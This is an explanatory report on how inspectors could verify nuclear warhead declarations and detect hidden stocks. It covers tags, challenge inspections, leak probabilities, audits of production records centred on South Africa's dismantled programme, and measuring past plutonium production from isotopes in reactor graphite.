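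Declarations will still contain honest mistakes, and NTI says any verification system needs a way to correct them. The state should therefore add each correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place. This is especially important for fissile material, where better measurements may change the totals. Fetter suggests declaring a range, such as 95 to 105 tonnes, so that a later revision doesn't look like an attempt to hide something.

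But the proofs, like warhead tests, cover only the warheads the state lists. If a state has 1,200 warheads and lists only 1,000, it can send valid proofs for those 1,000 indefinitely, and no proof will fail because of the other 200. By default, the commitments also do not reveal how many warheads the system is tracking.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that the system needs accurate initial data. They would take it from the databases that the two countries already use to manage their warheads, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. They argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep these accurate and that maintaining a false second database would be risky. If the records did not match the real locations, a warhead could go missing, and someone might steal it or use it without authority. Foreign satellites and intercepted signals might also expose inconsistencies.

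This is a good argument about warheads in active service. To falsify their records, a state would have to invent journeys and repairs that matched the movements of real trains and crews, and keep the story consistent for years while the other side chose entries to check.

The argument is much weaker for a hidden reserve. The state could report 1,000 warheads truthfully and keep a separate, accurate list of the 200 in a bunker. Its officers would know where every warhead was, so false records would not add to the risk of losing one. Satellites would also detect little if the warheads stayed in the bunker, and Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that satellites cannot tell nuclear weapons from conventional ones. The hidden warheads would need fresh tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, but Fetter points out that the state could store a 30-year supply with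 them.

Removing the 200 warheads from older records would probably be harder. They would have left traces in maintenance schedules, transport orders and parts lists, and the people who handled them would remember them. The state would have to deal with these records and witnesses before its first commitment, and a defector with an old copy of the database could still expose the omission.

There is a strong reason for states to commit to their declarations early, as Glaser and Philippe proposed. A state that doesn't yet know what limits a future treaty will set has less to gain from leaving warheads out, and it has had less time to alter its records to hide them. If it commits to an honest list of 3,000 warheads now, it cannot claim in ten years that the list contained only 2,000.

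## Searching for warheads that were not declared

A cryptographic commitment can make an undeclared warhead proof of a violation, but only after someone finds it. Inspectors would start at declared sites, which they have a right to enter. They would then have to search the rest of the country, where they may not know which buildings to check.

### Tags on every declared warhead

*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter, 1996) proposes that every declared warhead carry a unique tag, which the state lists in its declaration. The tag could be an existing serial number, a distinctive surface feature, or a bar code or hologram under tamper-proof tape. Any warhead without a valid tag would be direct evidence of cheating.

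If warheads are not tagged, a state caught with an extra warhead could say that it had moved the warhead recently and had not yet updated its declaration. The National Research Council thought inspectors would find this claim hard to disprove.

Tags also limit where a state can keep undeclared warheads. Fetter proposes surrounding each declared site with a monitored fence and equipping its few gates to detect any warhead that passes through. With these in place, the state could not bring an untagged warhead into its regular depots and workshops without being caught. It would need a second, secret system to store, repair and deploy such warheads, which would cost more and give other states more to discover.

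### Confirming that a site has no warheads

Inspectors also need to check places where the state says it has no warheads. *Evidence of absence*, a 2018 study by Podvig, Snyder and Wan for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that this is easier than authenticating a warhead. If the state is telling the truth, there is no secret design in the room to protect, so inspectors don't need an information barrier. They can also use methods that a state would never allow near a real warhead, such as firing neutrons into an object to see whether anything inside it undergoes fission.

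New START already had a simpler test for showing that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors measured the natural neutron background, then placed a detector between 7 cm and 2 m from the object and compared its count with a threshold:

*threshold = average background + 4 × √(average background)*

If the background averages 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Random variation would rarely produce a count that high, because a count averaging 100 typically varies by about 10.

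The test works for plutonium, but a warhead containing only HEU emits too few neutrons to register. The United States and Russia could rely on the test because they were confident that all their strategic warheads contained plutonium. Inspectors who cannot assume this would need the more intrusive methods, along with rules against shielding.

New START inspectors could examine missiles and bombers but not storage rooms. Podvig and colleagues propose extending inspections to these rooms, where inspectors would look for objects large enough to contain a warhead and test any they found. Some warheads are small. A Soviet estimate from the 1980s put the American W76, which submarines carry on their missiles, at about 92 kg.

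A state might try to remove its warheads before the inspectors arrive. Under New START, once inspectors named a base, it had one hour to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to hold one. A van too small to hold a missile could still carry a warhead out, so Podvig and colleagues suggest halting all movement once inspectors reach the base. The state could still remove the warheads before they got there, but it would have to do this before every inspection, and satellite images might eventually reveal the removals.

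Inspectors can also look for signs that a site regularly holds nuclear weapons, such as hardened doors, special alarm systems and troops certified to handle warheads. If they find none of these, the state is probably not using the site for long-term storage. It could still bring warheads there in an emergency, since almost any airfield can receive an aircraft carrying them.

### What satellites and intercepted signals can find

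To search beyond the declared sites, governments would first use their own satellites, other sensors and interception of communications, known together as national technical means. These would probably reveal an existing warhead bunker that a state had left off its declaration, because such bunkers are easy to recognise from above.

A state that cheated carefully would use an ordinary building instead. The National Research Council notes that a house-sized building could hold hundreds of warheads, and that a warehouse in an industrial complex would give few outward signs of its contents. The state could keep staff and traffic to a minimum and move warheads in unescorted commercial vans. The warheads would need occasional inspections and replacement parts, but a small crew could handle both without attracting attention. With so few people involved, there would be few messages to intercept.

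Radiation would not reveal the hidden store either, because detectors can pick up neutrons and gamma rays from unshielded fissile material only within about 100 metres, and the material is easy to shield. A detector with that range covers about 0.03 square kilometres, so inspectors would need roughly 32 million detector positions to cover a country of a million square kilometres. NTI also considered surveillance flights with optical and infrared sensors, of the kind the Open Skies Treaty allowed, but did not expect them to provide detailed information about where weapons were.

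In 1962, the United States failed to detect nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, even though it had strong reason to look for them. The Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its missiles, but Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so the United States could only watch ships from the air and sea. When the Soviet Union later removed the short-range weapons too, US intelligence missed their departure as well.

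Podvig and colleagues are more optimistic about finding a secret store away from military bases. They argue that a state would want guards, trained staff, maintenance, climate control and accurate records for its warheads, and that others would have a high chance of discovering the store over time. These needs would be much easier to meet for a small reserve than for warheads in active service, just as records would be easier to falsify. Fetter thinks a state could choose or design warheads that need little maintenance, with some parts lasting 20 or 30 years.

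### People who know about the warheads

The National Research Council considers a leak the surest way to find a hidden store. Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, for example, revealed what he said he knew about Israel's undeclared weapons programme. Senior officials defected from Iraq and North Korea, and insiders gave the Soviet Union many technical secrets of the wartime American bomb programme.

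A treaty could make leaks about undeclared warheads more likely. Under societal verification, each state would make it illegal to take part in a violation, require anyone who knew of one to report it to an international commission, and guarantee immunity to people who came forward. Inspectors could also request confidential interviews with the people most likely to know of violations. A state hiding warheads would try to choose loyal staff, but it could never be sure they would all stay loyal.

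Fetter warns against relying too heavily on whistleblowers, especially in countries with less open governments, such as China and Russia. He notes that even in the United States, officials can hide illegal activities for years if few people know about them. A legal promise of immunity would also do little to reassure someone who expects the government to ignore it.

The number of people who know makes a large difference. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the secret in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so within *t* years is:

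*1 − 0.999^(n × t)*

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If ten people know about a hidden store, the chance of a leak is about 1 per cent in a year and 10 per cent in ten years. For a secret production programme that employs 300 people, it is 26 per cent in a year and 95 per cent in ten. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and leaks are not really independent, but the example shows why a state would limit knowledge of a store to a handful of people.

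### Challenge inspections and blind searches

Inspectors need the right to enter a building they suspect holds undeclared warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The challenged state cannot legally refuse, although the treaty's executive council can reject a frivolous or abusive request. The state can protect secrets by removing papers, covering equipment or admitting inspectors only to rooms chosen at random. Inspections are harder to obtain under the nuclear test ban treaty, because at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive body must approve each one.

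Experts differ on whether the IAEA has a comparable power. The National Research Council cites the Additional Protocol, which supplements ordinary IAEA safeguards and gives inspectors broad access to suspect sites on 24 hours' notice. Shea, who worked in the agency's safeguards department for more than 24 years, writes in *On Creating the TPNW Verification System* (2020) that IAEA safeguards have no provision for challenge inspections and that adding one would be difficult. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, because the Protocol lets the agency seek access for stated reasons but does not let one state demand an inspection of another.

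Even an unlimited right of entry would achieve little if inspectors did not know where to go. Suppose a state has one hidden store among 10,000 plausible buildings, and inspectors visit 20 buildings a year at random. They have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the store each year. If an insider correctly tells them that the store is in an industrial district with 100 buildings, that chance rises to 20 per cent.

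| | No clue: 10,000 buildings | After the tip: 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the store in the first year | 0.2% | 20% |
| Chance of having found it after five years | 1% | 100% |
| Time needed to visit every building | 500 years | 5 years |

These figures assume that inspectors never visit a building twice, always recognise the store when they enter it, and have a correct tip. If the tip had a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance of success in the first year would be 10 per cent. The state might also move the warheads once it saw inspectors in the district. Inspectors would therefore do better to visit all 100 buildings at once, or to monitor the district by satellite while they searched it.

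A long series of clean inspections can create false confidence. If inspectors initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the state had a hidden store, ten years of blind searches that found nothing should lower their estimate only to about 19.7 per cent. Fetter makes the same point about monitoring in general, arguing that a well-hidden stock may give off no detectable sign, so the chance of having found it may hardly rise with time.

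A state that is hiding warheads could cite inspections that found nothing as evidence of its innocence and accuse its critics of persecuting it. Fetter adds that the state might plant false clues to send inspectors to the wrong places. He recommends frequent challenge inspections, including in countries that nobody suspects, so that a request for one does not amount to an accusation.

The National Research Council expected other governments to treat a refusal to allow an inspection as an admission of guilt if the accuser had presented a serious case. The accuser could protect its secret sources by using commercial satellite photographs as evidence. This would work better for a reactor than for a warehouse, which would look innocent in a photograph. For a warehouse, the accuser might have to choose between exposing an informant and making an unconvincing request.

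### Why secret production is easier to find

A state that makes new fissile material has much more to hide. The National Research Council compared two ways of producing ten significant quantities a year (80 kg of plutonium or 250 kg of HEU). A reactor making that much plutonium would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites could detect. The Council considered hiding such a reactor practically impossible. A state might put the reprocessing plant underground, but it would still need spent fuel from a reactor.

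HEU is much easier to make in secret if the state uses gas centrifuges, machines that separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The Council assumed that each kilogram of HEU takes 200 SWU, that one centrifuge provides 5 SWU a year, and that each SWU uses 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity:

- 250 kg × 200 SWU = 50,000 SWU a year
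- 50,000 ÷ 5 = 10,000 centrifuges
- 50,000 × 50 kWh = 2.5 million kWh a year, or an average of about 285 kilowatts

The Council rounded this to 300 kilowatts, about what many large commercial buildings use. The reactor gives off more than 800 times that much power as heat.

| | Plutonium reactor | Centrifuge plant | Store of existing warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 250 MW of heat | About 300 kW of electricity | Nothing unusual |
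| Natural uranium needed each year | About 80 tonnes | 44 to 72 tonnes | None |
| Size | Large, with distinctive features | About 10,000 square metres of floor | A house could hold hundreds |
| People | Several hundred for a complete secret programme | Several hundred for a complete secret programme | A handful |

A centrifuge plant also needs uranium, and satellites can easily identify mines and the mills that process the ore. If states had to declare their mines, inspectors could visit randomly chosen sites in areas with uranium deposits to look for secret mining. Safeguards on refined ore would make it harder to divert uranium from a declared mill to a secret plant.

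Air sampling is another way to look for production, and it too works better for plutonium. When a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. In 1999 an IAEA group representing 26 member states estimated what a network of 26 sampling stations could detect across a million square kilometres of the Middle East. The group concentrated on the 15 per cent of the area that was close enough to roads or railways, power lines and towns to support a secret plant.

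The group estimated that the network could detect a small reprocessing plant in 85 per cent of these places, with at least a 95 per cent chance of picking up one or more of its weekly releases. For a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of HEU a year, the figure was only 2 per cent, and that assumed the plant released 1 gram of uranium a year, when it might release as little as 0.01 gram. The estimates were based on emissions at existing plants, so a plant with a careful operator might be harder to detect. An operator could also trap the krypton by freezing it, although this would take extreme measures. The network would not detect stored warheads, because storing them involves no reprocessing or enrichment.

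Samples are far more useful once inspectors are inside a suspect building, where they can wipe a wall or tank with filter paper and analyse the particles. Inspectors found plutonium particles this way at North Korea's reprocessing plant and HEU particles at an Iranian centrifuge plant. The National Research Council judged that such samples would very probably reveal any significant secret enrichment or reprocessing at the site.

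A state with an undeclared store of plutonium or HEU could assemble warheads in almost any large building if it accepted greater danger to its workers. Fetter notes that US intelligence failed to identify specific sites for weapon design and manufacture in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea, but was much more successful at finding where states produced fissile material.

### What past discoveries say about hidden warheads

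The National Research Council reviewed the US intelligence record up to 2005 and found that, in every known case, the United States had learned of a foreign nuclear weapons programme well before the country built a device. US intelligence identified the Soviet Union's first production facilities by 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. It photographed Israel's Dimona site under construction in the late 1950s, and it identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China tested a bomb made with uranium from the plant.

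Analysts often got the details wrong. The Soviet test came sooner than most of them expected, and they thought the Lanzhou plant was still three years from operating. India's 1974 test came as a surprise, although the United States knew about the facilities behind it. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a larger programme than analysts had believed.

Iraq had pursued that programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fetter blames the failure of IAEA safeguards there mainly on the agency's inability to detect undeclared facilities. Iraqi officials later repeatedly gave inspectors false declarations. According to NTI, these often contradicted themselves or other evidence, so inspectors could confront the officials with the discrepancies and get closer to the truth.

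Iran also made false declarations, including that it had not conducted enrichment experiments outside safeguards. The IAEA disproved Iran's account by combining inspections, intelligence from member states and published research, including a dissertation and a journal article that described undeclared experiments. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA and foreign intelligence agencies identified a secret enrichment plant at Fordow.

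Shea argues that any system for finding hidden warheads must be able to use national intelligence, and says that more than ten states gave the IAEA information about Iran. But Fetter writes that a few powerful countries hold the best intelligence, and others may suspect them of using it selectively. If these countries shared it more widely, however, states that wanted to cheat could learn how to avoid detection.

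These successes are good evidence that others would discover a secret production programme, but much weaker evidence that they would find stored warheads. Investigators in Iraq and Iran could follow buildings, equipment, experiments and large numbers of staff, whereas a store of finished warheads needs little of this. The record is also biased, because a hidden store that nobody finds is never counted as a failure. A missed production programme is more likely to be counted, since the state may reveal it by testing a bomb.

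Other governments can detect a weapons programme without learning how many warheads it has made. The United States had watched the Soviet programme for more than 40 years when the CIA estimated in 1992 that Russia had about 30,000 warheads. Russia's atomic energy minister later said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which Fetter thought cast doubt on the CIA's estimate.

The National Research Council therefore judged that a complete secret production programme would very probably be found early, but that hidden warheads would remain a possibility for many years and perhaps several decades. It looked to the state's production records and measured stocks for indirect evidence of hidden warheads, and did not assume that inspectors would find the warheads themselves.

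## Auditing warhead and production records: the South African case

Inspectors can search a state's old warhead and production records for signs of a hidden stock without knowing where the stock is. The National Research Council compares this to a financial audit, in which accountants check that a company's balance agrees with its receipts and payments.

### How an audit works

For each type of warhead, the records should satisfy a simple equation:

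*warheads declared = assembled − dismantled − exploded in tests*

A state that has 1,200 warheads but wants to declare only 1,000 can make its books balance by deleting the records of 200 assemblies or inventing records of 200 dismantlements.

| | True history | Assemblies deleted | Dismantlements invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled | 3,000 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Dismantled | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,950 |
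| Exploded in tests | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Remaining | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Either lie leaves plutonium unaccounted for. If each warhead contains 4 kg, the 200 hidden ones contain 800 kg. If the state had really dismantled those warheads, or never built them, it would have that plutonium in storage, where inspectors could ask to weigh it. To explain why the plutonium isn't there, the state must claim that it produced less or lost more to waste, and falsify the records of its reactors and reprocessing plants as well.

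Old records also provide a second list to sample from. Inspectors can pick a serial number from an old maintenance log and ask to see that warhead, and the state must either produce it or document what happened to it. If they picked 60 of the 3,000 numbers at random, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one hidden warhead. The state would answer with a false dismantlement record, so the check works only if inspectors can recognise the forgery. If the state had instead deleted the hidden warheads from the assembly log, inspectors could not pick their numbers from it, so they should also take numbers from transport orders and other records kept elsewhere.

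Some evidence is outside the state's control. Another government may have old satellite photographs of lorries leaving an assembly plant in a month when the plant's records show no activity. Electricity use gives a check on gaseous diffusion plants, an early type of enrichment plant that used enormous amounts of power, but it would reveal much less about centrifuges.

| Check | What a forger would have to do |
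|---|---|
| Warhead totals | Delete assemblies, or invent dismantlements or tests |
| Serial numbers from old records | Remove the number from every record, or invent a dismantlement that fits the material accounts |
| Patterns over time | Avoid suspicious gaps, bursts of dismantling or unnaturally steady rates |
| Paper and ink | Rewrite documents with materials of the right age |
| Archived satellite images | Match the activity on particular dates without knowing which dates the other side photographed |
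| Electricity use | Alter the power records to match the false output |
| Uranium or plutonium balance | Falsify the feed, product or waste figures, and hope nobody measures the waste |

### Testing whether records are genuine

In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) tried to reconstruct the operation of JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018. They chose a week in 2010 for which temperature readings survived on paper rolls and radiation readings in digital files. The records for 6 February showed six shutdowns, and the reactor produced 67.1 per cent of the energy it would have produced at full power all day. Operators had also copied readings into a handwritten logbook at least once an hour. A forger trying to hide a day's operation would have had to change all three records and keep them consistent.

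Inspectors can also check a reactor's records against the radioactivity of its structure. Neutrons make the structure radioactive, so measuring it might reveal a false logbook. Göttsche (2024), in *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives*, examined whether the operating histories of two reactors in a civilian research programme at Karlsruhe, Germany, could be checked this way. Other countries have used reactors of the same type to make plutonium. He used the programme's archives and measurements that engineers had made while decommissioning the reactors. Göttsche recommends testing the documents against each other first and then against physical samples.

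If inspectors doubt a paper record, forensic examiners can try to date it. According to Reistad and colleagues, paper is difficult to date over a few decades, but ink is more promising. Some ink ingredients were sold only in certain years, and ink changes chemically as it ages, though the rate depends on how the document was stored. Infrared or ultraviolet light may reveal that someone altered an entry with a different ink. Examiners can also detect the impressions a pen left on up to seven sheets below, and use them to work out the order in which the pages were written.

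A forger could defeat some of these tests with unused old paper and ink, but would probably have to rewrite whole logbooks.

### Where an audit is weak

The National Research Council warns that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate. Reistad and colleagues published a hash of one JEEP II data file from 2010, but the hash can reveal only changes made after they accessed the file in July 2021.

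Many records no longer exist. Only about 75 of JEEP II's paper rolls survive, on shelves labelled "discard after 5 years". Britain's Ministry of Defence has acknowledged that many records from the early years of its nuclear programme were destroyed (Göttsche, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, 2024). Some of the surviving figures had no units. Waste records are often the worst, because people rushing to make weapons had little reason to measure what they threw away.

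The people who understand the records are also retiring. Reistad and colleagues needed an experienced JEEP II staff member to help interpret some entries.

Reistad and colleagues ask why a dishonest state would risk fabricating records when it could claim to have lost them. Inspectors could respond by assuming that a plant ran at full capacity in any period without records. This would remove the advantage of pretending to have lost them, but it would also cast suspicion on an honest state with a poor archive.

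### South Africa's six weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Pilot Enrichment Plant, near Pretoria, produced HEU between January 1978 and November 1989. The country completed six weapons, the first in 1979, and made the HEU core for a seventh. All were gun-type devices, which fire one piece of HEU into another.

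In February 1990 President de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled. Workers melted down the HEU and returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 30 October the government gave the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material and facilities that did not mention the weapons. Stumpf (1995), who ran the corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantlement, argues that the treaty did not require South Africa to disclose them.

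The inspectors therefore began auditing a former weapons programme before South Africa admitted that it had existed. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors can miss a great deal on a site visit when the host conceals what the site was for. During the audit, the inspectors visited a corrugated metal building in the Kalahari Desert, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. This was apparently the shed that, according to Stumpf, South Africa had built over one of its two nuclear test shafts.

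De Klerk revealed the programme on 24 March 1993, one day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents. He invited the IAEA to inspect what was left. Inspectors could not ask to see a warhead by serial number because none remained, so they instead compared the surviving logbooks, which recorded how each weapon was built, with handwritten lists of the parts removed during dismantlement. The identification numbers on the remaining parts matched the records, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

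The inspectors also traced the HEU that the Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons. They concluded that Armscor had returned all of it. But South Africa had kept no records of dismantling the non-nuclear parts of the first device, or of the natural and depleted uranium it had supplied to the weapons programme.

The inspectors advised South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months in case they had more questions, and then to destroy it. Records that can prove a declaration complete may also help someone build a bomb, but a state that destroys them gives up the chance of a second audit.

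### The uranium-235 balance

The inspectors needed to reconstruct the enrichment plant's output to determine whether it had made more HEU than South Africa declared, because matching HEU transfers could not show this.

One method works because enrichment separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium without creating or destroying any. The uranium-235 that enters a plant must equal the amount that leaves in the enriched product and the depleted waste, plus losses and anything still stuck in the equipment. In an example from the National Research Council, a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It produces 4 kg of 90 per cent HEU, containing 3.6 kg of uranium-235, and 996 kg of waste at 0.35 per cent, containing the other 3.5 kg.

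Now suppose that inspectors know how much natural uranium went in but are unsure about the waste.

| Uranium-235 in the waste | Weight of that uranium-235 | 90% HEU the plant must have made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 3.0 kg | 4.6 kg |
| 0.35% | 3.5 kg | 4.0 kg |
| 0.40% | 4.0 kg | 3.5 kg |

Because the waste weighs roughly 250 times as much as the HEU, an error of only 0.05 percentage points in the figure for its uranium-235 content changes the estimate of HEU by about 14 per cent.

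South Africa had measured its HEU carefully but had treated the waste as almost worthless. The uranium-235 content of the waste had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the years. Workers had typically filled each storage cylinder in five or six layers without mixing the contents, so a single sample might not represent the whole cylinder.

Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the figures needed to calculate the resulting uncertainty. The plant had produced an estimated 370,643 kg of waste, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points:

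- 370,643 kg × 0.456% ≈ 1,690 kg of uranium-235 in the waste
- 370,643 kg × 0.071% ≈ 263 kg for one standard error
- 2 × 263 kg ≈ 526 kg for two standard errors

The 526 kg is therefore the margin of error on the uranium-235 in the HEU, not an amount that inspectors found to be missing. (Cochran's abstract gives 256 kg, but his text and calculations give 526 kg.) That much uranium-235 would make about 584 kg of 90 per cent HEU, enough for nearly ten weapons at the 60 kg each that Cochran assumed South Africa's design might need.

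South African officials said the margin was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below about 105 kg. It was in the worrying direction, because the declared HEU contained less uranium-235 than the balance predicted. The discrepancy would disappear if the waste averaged 0.484 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.456 per cent.

A gap of 105 kg is only 0.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to measurement error. But inspectors could also have seen a gap that size if South Africa had hidden enough HEU for about two weapons, so the balance alone could not settle whether it had. Cochran pointed out that better measurements might make the discrepancy larger or smaller.

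### Recalculating the plant's output

The inspectors also used the plant's operating history to calculate how much HEU it could have made. They examined thousands of records, including those showing how many enrichment stages were working, what went in and out, and how much electricity the plant used. The electricity figures went back only to 1980. Kretzschmar, in *Digging in the past to pave the way for the future*, adds that the inspectors interviewed former staff and tested documents for authenticity.

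At first the inspectors overestimated the plant's output. South Africa had developed its own enrichment process, which used a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen, and the inspectors had to learn how it behaved. Uranium had become stuck in the filters, and a chemical reaction in August 1979 had shut the plant down for months. It did not produce HEU again until July 1981. The plant had also spent part of 1986 making reactor fuel. Once the inspectors had accounted for factors like these, their estimate of how much HEU the plant could have produced agreed with the declared amount.

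In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance had shrunk substantially. The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent and that the plant could have produced the declared amount of HEU. Measurements of some waste samples supported this conclusion. According to the National Research Council, they confirmed the inspectors' calculation that the waste contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts recorded.

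### Why one account gives 526 kg and another gives 25 kg

The National Research Council says the final figures agreed to within "less than 25 kilograms", or roughly 5 per cent of the declared HEU. This figure and the 526 kg margin probably come from different calculations, so they need not conflict. The 526 kg is the uncertainty in a balance that depended on poorly measured waste, while the 25 kg describes how closely the declared HEU matched the inspectors' final reconstruction, which drew on daily operating records, technical documents and interviews.

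A speaker in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US national laboratory PNNL, supports this explanation. He says inspectors could not use a uranium-235 balance to estimate HEU production because almost all the material was in the waste.

The smaller margin is only as reliable as the operating records. Very little HEU could be missing if the records were genuine and the inspectors understood the plant. But if someone had falsified the records convincingly, the inspectors would have had to rely on the waste, where the uncertainty was much larger. The authenticity tests and South Africa's cooperation therefore mattered as much as the calculation.

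Outsiders cannot check the 25 kg figure because South Africa kept its true HEU total secret. If 25 kg was about 5 per cent of the declared HEU, the total was around 500 kg, whereas Cochran estimated the equivalent of 735 kg of 90 per cent HEU.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone measured all the waste. The National Research Council wrote in 2005 that the IAEA had decided a full survey of about 600 cylinders was not worth the expense. Göttsche reports that inspectors later measured the various forms of waste in full, over several years, and then stated that all the HEU was accounted for. Both could be true if the IAEA changed its mind after 1993. Göttsche does not give a date for the work or a final margin of error.

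### What the case implies for larger programmes

According to Stumpf, the IAEA spent 21 months comparing the plant's records with its declared output. Work on low-enriched uranium continued after that. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's annual statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Part of that delay was legal, because the IAEA requires a state to adopt the Additional Protocol before it can reach this conclusion, and South Africa did not do so until 2002.

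Conditions for the audit were unusually good. All the HEU had come from one plant, and the operators had kept many records from the 1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep them for only five years. South Africa offered inspectors access to any place at any time, "within reason". But it withheld shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities.

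The United States stores about 500,000 tonnes of depleted uranium in some 60,000 cylinders, more than a thousand times as much as South Africa's pilot plant produced. An error of 0.001 percentage points in the average uranium-235 content of that waste would equal 5 tonnes of uranium-235, or about 200 significant quantities. US plants also made many products and sometimes used recycled uranium as feed, so inspectors would have to reconstruct a far more complicated history. The National Research Council expects Russia's stocks to be similarly large and complex.

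South Africa had also given up all its weapons, so inspectors could measure every kilogram of HEU it declared. If a state keeps some warheads and the amount of material in them secret, inspectors will be uncertain about both its past production and its current stock.

Larger programmes may have better records in some areas. Reistad and colleagues note that the operating records of many, if not all, US plutonium production reactors reportedly survive. Governments could make a future audit easier by preserving such records now, by hashing the digital files and by interviewing staff before they retire. They could also measure and label waste before burying it, since South Africa's neglected cylinders caused much of the IAEA's difficulty.

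## Measuring past plutonium and uranium production from physical traces

A state might falsify a plant's records, but changing the plant itself to match would be much harder. Fetter (1993) therefore proposed in *Nuclear Archaeology* that inspectors measure the physical traces that plutonium and HEU production leaves. The title became the name of the field, which now covers records as well as measurements.

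### Isotopes in reactor graphite

A plutonium production reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to split uranium. The early weapons programmes mostly used graphite. A graphite reactor is a large stack of blocks with as many as 2,000 fuel channels, each about 6 metres long. The operator replaces the uranium fuel many times, but the graphite stays in place for the life of the reactor.

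Uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split. Some of these neutrons turn uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, and others pass through the graphite. The more plutonium the fuel has produced, the more neutrons have passed through the graphite around it. Physicists call this exposure the fluence and measure it in neutrons per square centimetre.

Even very pure graphite contains a few parts per million of other elements, such as boron. Natural boron has two isotopes. Boron-10 readily absorbs slow neutrons and turns into lithium, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any. The ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 therefore falls as the fluence rises:

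*R = R₀ exp(−σΦ)*

*R* is the ratio today, *R₀* is the natural ratio of about 0.248, and *Φ* is the fluence. The cross-section *σ* measures how readily a boron-10 nucleus absorbs neutrons. Inspectors measure a ratio because they know the natural proportions of the isotopes but probably won't know how much boron the graphite originally contained.

Suppose a laboratory measures a ratio of 0.100 in one sample. The cross-section of boron-10 for slow neutrons is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres, although a real calculation would adjust it for neutron speeds in that reactor.

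- 0.248 ÷ 0.100 = 2.48, and the natural logarithm of 2.48 is 0.908
- 0.908 ÷ (3.8 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre

A computer model of the fuel channel then converts fluence into the amount of plutonium produced. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) reports that at the point sampled in BEPO, an early British reactor, a fluence of about 10²¹ corresponded to 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel. If production is roughly proportional to fluence, the example sample implies about 0.038 grams per centimetre. A core with 2,000 channels of 6 metres each would have made about 46 kg if the fluence had been the same everywhere.

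In practice the fluence is higher in the middle of the core than at the edges, so inspectors need samples from many places. A machine inserted into the fuel channels cuts out pieces of graphite about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long and records where each came from. The laboratory cleans them, because boron from the environment would distort the ratio. Analysts convert each measurement into a local plutonium estimate and fit a three-dimensional map to the results. *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced* (Heasler, Burr and colleagues, 2006) improves the fit by including the shape that reactor physics predicts.

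The total can be more accurate than the individual samples because their random errors partly cancel. In an illustration by Gesh, simulated data points had errors of up to 10 per cent, but the curve fitted through them was within 1 per cent of the truth. Fitting a curve does not remove an error that affects every sample in the same way, such as a mistake in the reactor model.

### Why long-running reactors need titanium

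Each isotope ratio works best over a limited range of fluence. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, show how an error in the ratio affects the result. For the boron equation, their formula becomes:

*percentage error in fluence = percentage error in ratio ÷ σΦ*

In the example above, *σΦ* is 0.908, so a 1 per cent error in the ratio causes a 1.1 per cent error in the fluence. Early in a reactor's life, when *σΦ* might be only 0.05, the same error would cause a 20 per cent error in the fluence.

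At high fluence, too little boron-10 is left to measure, although by the formula boron keeps getting better as the fluence rises. Fetter estimated that a production reactor running for 40 years at half its capacity would reach a fluence of 10²² to 10²³. At 10²², *σΦ* for boron is 38 and the boron-10 has practically disappeared. Any boron-10 the laboratory found would probably be contamination.

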